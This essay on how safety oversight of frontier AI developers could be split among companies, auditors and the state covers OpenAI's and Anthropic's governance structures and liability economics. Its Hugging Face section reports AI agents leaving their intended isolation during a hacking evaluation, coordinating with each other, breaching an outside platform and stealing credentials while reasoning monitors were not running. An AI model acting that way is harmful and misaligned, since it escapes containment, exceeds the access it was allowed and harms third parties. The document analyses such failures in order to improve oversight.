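# Dividing Safety Oversight of AI Developers with Public-Interest Mandates between the Companies, Their Auditors and the State

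## The tasks of safety oversight and who can do them

Safety oversight of AI developers means deciding what precautions a company must take against the harm its models could do, and making sure the company takes them. The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on these companies, defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best. Statutes define frontier developers by computing power, revenue or spending.

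The usual argument for oversight is economic. A developer that makes a bad mistake may hurt people who never bought its product or agreed to the risk, and it will not bear most of that harm itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, bases its case for government intervention on this point.

Two of the leading developers differ from ordinary regulated firms because they have also bound themselves to serve the public. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that it reorganised in 2025 as a public benefit corporation but technically remains under a nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company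 affects. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a separate trust can appoint four of its seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, so calling such a company a private operator means only that the state does not run it.

A public-interest mandate is a legally recorded purpose beyond profit. It might be a reason to trust these companies with more of their own oversight than a chemical plant or an airline would get. But according to experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Anthropic keeps wide leeway over how to measure the benefit it has promised. Oversight also covers several quite different jobs, and one could sensibly trust a company with some of them but not others.

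### Four tasks and three parties

Suppose a developer is halfway through training a model when its staff find in tests that the model may be able to mount serious cyberattacks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that AI models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

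Safety oversight involves four tasks. The first is setting standards, such as what level of hacking ability is too high and what must happen when a model reaches it. The second is taking precautions, which might mean cutting the model off from the internet, guarding the files that contain it, restricting who may use it, or stopping the training run. The third is verification, which means checking whether a safety claim is true or a duty was met, using evidence the checker did not have to take on trust. For example, if the company says that the model has no route to the internet, a verifier looks for one. The fourth is enforcement, which requires the power to make an unwilling company fix the problem or stop.

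Brundage and colleagues arrive at nearly the same list from the auditor's perspective. They say frontier safety needs standards, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that companies do. All three concern the precautions.

The company, a private third party or the state can do these jobs, though the borders between them are a little blurry. *Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for this sort of checking, counts a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control as a first party, like the company's own staff. A third party must be independent of the company and have no interest in the product as a user. Some regulators are therefore second parties, since they act for the people who use the product. Writers on AI use the terms more loosely, and Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a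 government body, as an example of third-party assessment. It is more useful to treat the state separately, because a state can compel a company to grant access, while a private body can do so only if a law or a contract gives it the right.

Among private third parties, Stein and colleagues distinguish auditors whom the developer selects or pays from the more independent auditors whom a public body appoints. They put academics and civil society groups with the more independent auditors.

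### Five pure arrangements

Four tasks and three parties give 81 ways of handing out the work, most of them silly. Five are worth knowing as pure types.

| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Takes the precautions | Verifies | Enforces | What happens after the cyberattack finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Company | Company | Company | Company | Managers compare the test result with the company's own threshold and decide whether to go on |
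| Company-written rules enforced by the state | Company | Company | Company, with the state checking its disclosures | State | The company applies the threshold it has published; the state can act if it ignores that threshold |
| Licensed private verifiers | State | Company | Licensed private body | State | An outside team checks the tests and the isolation of the model; the state acts on its conclusion |
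| Direct public inspection | State | Company | State | State | Government testers examine the model themselves and can order a halt |
| Public operation | State | State | State | State | The agency that is training the model decides whether the model is too dangerous |

The industry started with self-regulation, mainly through safety frameworks, documents in which developers state which risks they track, at what thresholds they will act, and what they will do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by May 2025. American federal policy still leans towards self-regulation, and Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, describes the administration as largely favouring voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Under pure self-regulation, a company might respond to the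 cyberattack finding with excellent precautions, but it would not have to tell anyone outside about the finding.

When the state enforces company-written rules, the developer still sets the threshold but faces a legal consequence for ignoring it. California's law of this type took effect in January 2026, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other states with frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The state has very little to enforce if a company's rule is as vague as "we will take appropriate steps if cyber capabilities become severe".

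When private verifiers are licensed, the company no longer sets the standard, and an independent verification organisation (IVO) does the checking. An IVO is a private body that a public authority designates or licenses to assess AI developers. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor recommended that the state license such bodies and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or competence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state then has to police both the developer and the verifier.

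Stein and colleagues found that American public bodies were heavily involved in every stage of auditing an aircraft. AI has only a partial version of this direct public inspection. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its American counterpart tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But as of December 2025, developers could decline outside assessment, so the inspectors were doing only the verifying part of oversight.

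Public operation removes the shareholders, and so the most obvious reason to hurry, but it also means the state inspects itself. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because this keeps power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. A state that trained the models, set the limits and checked its own compliance would be the extreme case of that concentration.

Actual regimes mix the types. According to Tam, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which adds an outside verifier to a law built around safety frameworks. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that spread the tasks more widely. The state would set baseline standards and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, companies would build the means to shut their models down,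 and independent bodies would test and verify throughout training and deployment.

Even a single task can be split between parties. Stein and colleagues break an audit into three steps: developing it, collecting the evidence, and judging the evidence. In American telecommunications, private auditors collect and judge the security information on radio devices, and public bodies only judge the auditors. In aviation, public bodies play a large part in all three steps. The two industries seem to differ in what the paper calls criticality. Public bodies do more when the information is sensitive, when checking is expensive, when the risk is uncertain, and when outsiders could suffer serious harm.

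The cyberattack finding meets all four conditions. The details of a working attack are dangerous in themselves, thorough testing requires scarce experts, nobody knows how much better a half-trained model will get, and the victims could be hospitals or banks that never dealt with the developer. By this reasoning, Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical model tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors would handle more routine checks under public supervision. Their study lends some support to this division, but it describes who does the auditing in nine mostly American regimes and did not measure whether those regimes prevent accidents.

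### Evaluation, audit, certification and inspection

People use these words interchangeably in arguments about AI, which causes a lot of confusion. For example, a company that announces "external evaluation" of its model has promised much less than an audit.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In the example, testers give the model a practice network to attack and record how far it gets. The result shows how the model behaved under those conditions, but not whether the company has secured the computers the model runs on or whether anyone in charge has read the result.

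An audit is a structured verification of a company's claims and practices against a stated standard, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. ISO/IEC add that the requirements come first, because an auditor who does not know what the company was supposed to do cannot know what evidence to collect. In the cyberattack case, auditors would treat the evaluation as one input and check whether the testers gave the model the tools that a real attacker would have. They would also compare the company's account of how it isolated the model with the system logs, and interview the staff who did it. Stein and colleagues use "audit" more broadly to include exploratory testing and monitoring, while Homewood and colleagues call a check a "review" when the company volunteers for it, partly because audits tend to be more formal and to give a higher level of assurance.

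A check may end with a certification, which in ISO/IEC's terms is a statement about a product, process or organisation that only a third party can issue. A company that vouches for itself issues a declaration instead. A statement that a checker is competent and impartial is an accreditation. None of these is a legal guarantee by itself.

ISO/IEC defines inspection as examining something and determining whether it conforms to requirements, allowing for professional judgement where the requirements are general. Anyone competent can do that. In regulation, however, the word usually suggests an official with a legal right to enter, and "public inspection" has that sense. In the cyberattack case, the inspector would come to the data centre whether or not the company had invited them.

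ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about events that have already occurred and results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use, where a checker can confirm at most that the claim is plausible. An auditor can verify that the company disconnected the model on Tuesday, but can only validate a claim that the same safeguards will hold once millions of people are using a finished version. Many of the safety claims that people care about most are about future use.

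### Compliance and adequacy

Even a rigorous audit can miss unacceptable risk if the standard it applies is poor. A company can comply with its plan even if the plan is inadequate, meaning that following it would not make the risk acceptable. Homewood and colleagues limit their proposal to compliance and leave adequacy to a separate kind of review.

Suppose the developer's framework requires it to isolate any model that completes half of a set of hacking exercises. The model completes 40 percent, training continues, and an auditor confirms that the company followed its framework. If the exercises were much harder than the attacks criminals use, the company has complied with an inadequate plan. A company can also break a needlessly strict rule of its own without making anyone less safe.

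Some frameworks make adequacy even harder to determine. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have deployed. A developer could then comply fully with its framework while risk rose across the industry.

Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit is worth little if it only confirms a company's claim that it "thought about safety". They propose auditing companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own promises. This helps, but it leaves the difficulty of setting a meaningful standard to whoever writes the regulations and decides what counts as best practice. How much risk of a cyberattack a hospital should bear for the sake of a better model is only partly a technical question, because engineers can estimate the risk but have no special authority to accept it on the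 hospital's behalf.

### Knowledge, motive and answerability

Any division of the four tasks has to deal with differences in what the parties know, what they want, and who can hold them to account.

Most of the knowledge is inside the company, often with a few people. Homewood and colleagues note that the staff who implement a safety framework know things that customers and governments do not, and that senior managers and directors may not know either. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep pace with new models. This favours leaving precautions to the developer, since a regulator could hardly work out how to isolate a model it has never seen. It is a weaker reason to let the developer judge the danger. Brundage and colleagues also stress that developers have a limited view of the risks their systems pose to the outside world, and that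 auditors who work with several companies can spot patterns that no single company would notice. A state's security services probably also know more than any AI company about how the state's enemies attack power grids.

Whoever oversees safety must be willing to act on a danger as well as able to detect it. A developer that pauses a training run would lose money and perhaps its lead, while most of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on others. A public-interest mandate is meant to correct this incentive, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Private auditors may hesitate to raise problems because they want to be hired again. Governments also have mixed motives, since they may want to use a model that is good at cyberattacks.

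If the attack happens, victims or the state can sue a company, a licensing authority can put a verifier out of business, and voters can dismiss a government, though slowly and for many reasons at once. Dividing the tasks brings in more knowledge and more independent motives, but it also lets each party blame the others. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. If a licensed verifier had approved OpenAI's safeguards a month earlier, the company's lawyers would presumably have begun their defence by citing that approval.

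## What a public-interest mandate obliges a company to do

Delaware law requires the directors to balance shareholders' interests against wider ones. At Anthropic, the public benefit they must weigh is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale.

The law does not specify how much profit a company should give up for a given gain in safety. Directors can claim to have balanced the interests whether they delay a model by six months or release it immediately, and a court will rarely disagree. Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law treats their decision as satisfying their duties if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the matter, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve.

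Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty; the statute gives the public no claim against the directors. Section 367 requires the shareholders who sue to own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that size 2 percent would cost about $30 billion, so the lower threshold for listed companies makes a big difference. But even a shareholder with $2 million in stock would be suing to make the company spend more of the shareholders' money on other people. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack might sue for the damage under another law, but it could not sue the directors for balancing the interests badly.

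So the basic legal form permits caution more than it compels it, though the permission is still useful. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even when this hurts shareholder value in the near term. Shareholders who later complained about lost revenue would have a hard time claiming they were surprised. But a duty strong enough to replace outside oversight would have to come from something beyond the basic form. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added to that form in very different ways.

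### What OpenAI accepted in October 2025

OpenAI's obligations go further because a charity controls the business. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware opened a review in October 2024, and under pressure from both states the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. A year after the review opened, the two attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

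The most important of these, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), replaces the duty to balance interests when directors of the new public benefit corporation decide safety and security issues. On those issues, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The company's certificate of incorporation includes this rule. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity.

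The ordinary balance applies to every other subject, but it is unclear which subjects count as safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the whole transaction, regrets in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. In a later review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the company has never publicly described how it interprets "safety and security". The coalition also asks whether the safety committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

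The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that gives it sole power to appoint the company's directors. Both the Foundation and a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, but the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this vote against directors who take the mission too seriously. The Foundation held about 26 percent of the common equity at the restructuring, so removing a director without its support would presumably require nearly all the other shareholders to agree.

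The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee. Under the California agreement, the committee oversees safety practices in model development and deployment, and a contract with the company must give it an effective right of approval over safety and security actions. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. On paper, this solves much of the adequacy problem, since the committee can reject a framework even if the staff have complied with it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

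The states receive information and advance notice of some changes. Senior company executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

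Twenty-one days' notice is much weaker than a veto, since an attorney general who disliked a change would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation to drop it or go to court. The agreement also guarantees the Foundation's control only as long as it holds its special stock, which its board can give up. A critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure kept it from getting a good price on the stock market, he would not be surprised if the company asked the states to modify the agreement.

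### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so the states could not use their power over charities to bargain with it in the same way. The company designed its own addition to the basic form. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and who are insulated from any financial interest in the company.

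The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which pays them nothing but lets them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a close reading of the company's certificate of incorporation before the listing, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant in October 2026, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust therefore had the right to fill a majority of the seats, but Amodei would have made the decision if the six sitting directors had split evenly.

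Choosing directors is an indirect way to control safety. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out, although directors it elects could. The Trust also advises Anthropic's board and leaders. Neither role lets it stop a model's release, so a worried trustee would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The directors would also have the ordinary duty to balance, which appears on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus without any exception for safety.

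Critics have mostly asked who can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no supermajority override in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

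The prospectus of October 2026 gave one special share to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. According to Anthropic, this share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder who stays gets one vote on how to use the share. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the full prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than founders hold a separate class of stock, which gives them votes only on limited matters.

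If that reading is right, the listing has protected Anthropic's mission against outside investors and left it more dependent on the founders. This may be a good trade, because the usual fear about a stock-market listing is that fund managers will push for faster growth, and here they can't outvote the founders. But two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also run the company, so the people the Trust might need to restrain have a large say in whether it can. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using a Nasdaq exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent. Anthropic does tell investors in its prospectus that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

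The company's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust had elected both. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of the committee's expertise, though Narasimhan presumably has more experience than most technology executives of waiting for regulatory approval.

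### The case for lighter oversight

One argument is that a company with a public-interest mandate needs less outside oversight than an ordinary one. Outside oversight exists largely because a company's owners profit from risks that other people bear. On this argument, if the directors owe their loyalty to those other people, the conflict of interest disappears at the top. Decisions would then rest with people who know the models well and want what the public wants, so an outside inspector would mainly add delay.

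The conclusion follows only if the mandate binds the company, the directors learn what they need to know, they can put the mandate ahead of revenue, and someone can enforce it when they don't.

OpenAI's mandate places a fairly tight legal duty on its directors where safety is concerned. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, two states have recorded it, and it specifies what directors must ignore. Anthropic's directors have a much looser duty. But some of OpenAI's grandest promises have no legal force. The OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of principles, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The states made the company adopt these principles. Not For Private Gain nevertheless argues that the promise, which is not in the certificate of incorporation, would have to be there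 to bind the company legally.

The mission-only rule also excludes less than it seems to. A director may not cite pleasing investors as a reason for a quick release, but could support the same release by arguing that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival, which would be bad for humanity. The rule allows this second argument, which may even be correct, because it concerns the mission.

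### What the directors know

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, receives everything that OpenAI regularly shares with the company's board, plus anything else it shares with that board about safety and security. This gives him broad access if the board is well informed, but it won't alert him to problems that managers keep to themselves or never hear about.

A committee with its own staff could investigate for itself, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that this committee had any. All its members are part-time directors, and the Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grant-making and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety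 research, so his answer doesn't prove that he overlooked the committee, but it is consistent with the committee having no investigators.

The California agreement makes this hard to excuse. The company must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The Foundation can therefore demand staff for the committee at any time. OpenAI has not published the contract governing this support, and the company may be giving the committee more help than outsiders can see.

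The committee's expertise improved in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it. He led research at OpenAI until 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and has since worked on evaluating frontier models for the American government. The OpenAI Foundation announced him as a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board, which lets him hear the board's discussions but does not make him a director of the company.

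The appointment strengthened the company's internal oversight but weakened the state's. Christiano kept his post as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests models, but he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from everything related to OpenAI. His recusal matters because very few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous.

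### Acting against revenue

The best evidence that the committee can say no is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that many other times its requests for more information had held up a release in practice. He said it had met no pushback.

This testimony rules out the most cynical view, that the committee exists only on paper, but it is less clear how much more it proves. The public does not know when the committee asked for the delays, or why. The committee held much the same powers before the restructuring, so one or both requests may predate the agreements with the states. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked for anything that would seriously hurt the business. Waiting a week to finish some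 tests does little harm, but waiting six months could let a competitor take the market. The argument for lighter oversight depends on having directors who would accept the six-month delay.

OpenAI can point to other decisions that worked against its commercial interests. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at a real competitive disadvantage to itself.

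The overlap between the boards gives more reason for doubt. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company's first year under the agreements. Christiano's appointment met the states' requirement of a second such director about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine would have to judge, as the Foundation's directors, whether they had done well enough as the company's directors to keep their seats. The agreement requires annual training on their separate duties, which may help a conscientious person notice a conflict, but the same nine directors would still be voting on their own seats.

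Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten people who were directors before Christiano arrived as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. Such ties can create conflicting incentives. A bank that buys OpenAI's models may want better ones soon, but it also has strong reasons not to want AI systems that break into computers.

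The Foundation's share of the company was worth roughly $190 billion to $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation, by the coalition's estimate. It also holds a warrant that will bring it more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain objected in 2025 that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed. The objection holds even though the money would go to charity, because a director can sincerely believe that another $100 billion for curing diseases would serve the mission of benefiting humanity.

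### Who can enforce the mandate

Unusually for a company, OpenAI answers to public officials who can take its nonprofit's directors to court over the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. The commercial reasons would be hard to prove, because directors can approve the same release for different reasons and the minutes will show only that they voted for it.

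An attorney general would need to know what the directors had heard and discussed. He can ask at the regular meetings, although nothing about their content is public. The agreement lets him hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that require 21 days' notice, not to check whether a model is safe. California's attorney general has since shown that he will go to court by suing OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks.

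The annual report is supposed to be everyone else's main source of information, but the agreement requires only that it demonstrate progress towards the mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September. The coalition asked for an account of how the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, and how it learned of safety incidents. OpenAI could satisfy the wording of the agreement by reporting at length on charitable grants and leaving out everything the coalition asked for.

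At Anthropic, the Trust can enforce the mandate by replacing directors, and shareholders can sue over how directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the public interest. The trust agreement is private, so the public can't check what the trustees must do or who could enforce those duties.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories.

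The table follows Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, with the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery from the company's own later account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they decided |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated exchange messages on an improvised board | A team at OpenAI notices in May but does not understand the significance |
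| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advise that stopping it is not required |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | OpenAI patches it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | The company goes ahead three days after the crash |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI does not realise that its agents are responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack publicly | It has also reported the attack to law enforcement |
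| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | It moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | |

According to OpenAI's disclosures, people saw parts of the problem but did not connect them. The company called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot" and acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. In August it promised new safeguards and a revised safety framework, and slowed its training in the meantime.

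The coalition Not For Private Gain thinks the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. It cites the advice of 27 June, the quick restart in July, and an employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It rates OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues.

The dates support the charge of carelessness better than the charge of greed. Cyber evaluations are a safety measure, since a company that stops running them learns less about how dangerous its model is. Staff could have restarted them on 7 July for safety reasons or because a product was late, and the published sequence of events doesn't show which. Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems after errors in test set-ups. Anthropic has a public-interest mandate and Meta does not, which suggests that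 a mandate does not protect against this kind of mistake, although the coalition judged OpenAI's case the most serious.

The sequence of events casts much more doubt on the assumption that directors learn what they need to know. OpenAI's staff made the decisions on 27 June and 7 July, but the mission-only rule applies to directors and committee members. It can affect an incident responder's decision only if someone reports the problem to them or the directors have already told staff when to stop. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the problem before the attack. Either the committee did not know, and so could not use its right of approval, or it knew and let the tests continue. Its best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped in either case, because the agents were running on models still in training and testing.

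OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has separately investigated how the agents behaved. What the committee itself knew in June is among the facts still to be established, and the committee is badly placed to investigate it.

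## When profit and public safety pull apart

Safety is often profitable. A developer whose coding agent deletes customers' files will lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix the agent. A public-interest mandate makes a difference only where a precaution is worth more to the public than to the company that pays for it. Economists have described several causes of this gap, and the remedies differ.

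### Harm larger than the company

In the simplest conflict between profit and public safety, a company ignores harm to outsiders unless someone makes it pay. Courts usually do so by holding the company liable, so a developer that must compensate a hospital for a cyberattack has a reason to prevent one.

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what the company owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

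Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that much care, and H the harm an accident does. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)H. A risk-neutral company with assets A, strictly liable for accidents, minimises x + p(x)A, so it spends too little on care whenever A is well below H.

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. A developer has a finished model and could spend another month on safety work before launch. The delay would cost the company $2 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.5 percentage points. The company could pay at most $300 billion of that harm.

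| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm occurs | $1 trillion | $300 billion |
| Value of cutting its chance by 0.5 points | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the month's delay | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Better choice | Delay | Launch |

The company launches, although nobody in it has misjudged the risk or broken a rule. A mandate can change the decision by making directors count some of the $700 billion that outsiders would lose without compensation. Waiting cuts the chance of that loss by half a percentage point, which is worth $3.5 billion to outsiders. It would leave the company $0.5 billion worse off, so the company delays if it counts at least one seventh of the harm to others.

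The required fraction rises quickly from one seventh as the cost of waiting increases. If a month's delay cost $3 billion, directors would have to count three sevenths of the harm to others to justify waiting, and at $4 billion they would have to count five sevenths. Delaware's duty to balance interests sets no fraction, so in the original one-seventh case directors could weight outsiders' losses at one tenth and launch, or at one fifth and wait.

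### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is that nobody can measure the half a percentage point. An executive keen to launch may sincerely believe that the month's delay would cut the risk by only 0.1 points. On that estimate, the delay would be worth $1 billion even to society, and launching would be right. A mandate to count the harm in full wouldn't help if the estimate was wrong, and the company usually produces the estimate.

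The example also assumes that victims can prove their case. If the company had only an even chance of having to pay, its directors would need to count nearly three tenths of the uncompensated harm to decide to wait. The $300 billion might also not be available to pay victims, because a developer's market value rests largely on expected future profits, and a catastrophe could wipe out those expectations by the time the victims sued.

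The $2 billion in lost revenue is a poor measure of how much the delay would harm society. Some of that revenue would go to a rival, which does not harm the public. But users would wait a month for the model's benefits, most of which never appear in the company's accounts. Further months of delay would presumably improve safety less than the first, and even the first would improve it very little if the staff have no particular plan for it.

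The calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives stronger incentives, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability. Suppose the chance of harm is 2 percent now and 1.5 percent after the delay. Under strict liability, waiting saves the company 0.5 percent of $300 billion, or $1.5 billion, in expected payments. Under a negligence rule, if a court would treat an immediate launch as negligent and a delayed one as careful, waiting saves the full 2 percent, or $6 billion, and the company waits without any mandate.

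For this to work, the developer has to know in advance that a court would require the extra month. Courts have little experience with frontier models, and a developer might reasonably guess that following ordinary industry practice would be enough. A public authority that set a clear standard could therefore strengthen liability as well as enforce the standard directly.

### Work that is hard to measure or specify

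A company rich enough to pay for every accident may still neglect safety, because its managers can't easily tell who is doing safety work well. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay people when some of their work is hard to judge. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) summarises its finding that strong incentives to pursue one objective, such as profit, can make people shirk on others, such as quality. This helps explain why an employer may pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers would respond strongly to a bonus.

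At an AI developer, revenue, benchmark scores and release dates are easy to measure, but an engineer who closes a gap in a test network before any agent finds it has no comparable result to report. Bonuses for shipping quickly could therefore draw effort away from safety even if every executive valued safety highly. A regulator can create the same problem if it judges developers by one hacking test, because they then have a reason to improve the test result instead of reducing the danger the test is meant to reveal.

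Hart and colleagues study a government that must decide whether to run a service or hire a contractor. No contract can cover everything, so the provider can save money in ways that lower quality without breaking the contract. A contractor needs nobody's permission and keeps the savings, while a public employee needs the government's approval and gets only part of the benefit. The employee therefore has less reason to look for savings, but also less reason to look for improvements. Private provision is generally cheaper, and its quality can be better or worse.

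This is the classic economic case for public operation, and it is strongest where hidden cost-cutting does serious damage and innovation matters little. Hart and colleagues apply it to prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring less educated guards and training them less. They also describe how supervision failed at an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. ESMOR, the company that ran the centre, told its guards not to share information with the federal officials working there. Several months before a riot at the centre, it also encouraged the government to reassign an officer who had complained about the facility. The officials had powers under the contract that they did not use.

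Regulation is also a kind of incomplete contract, as Hart and colleagues point out, so the argument extends to a developer that does not work for the state. If a rule requires a company to monitor its agents, the company can comply with a cheaper monitor that misses more.

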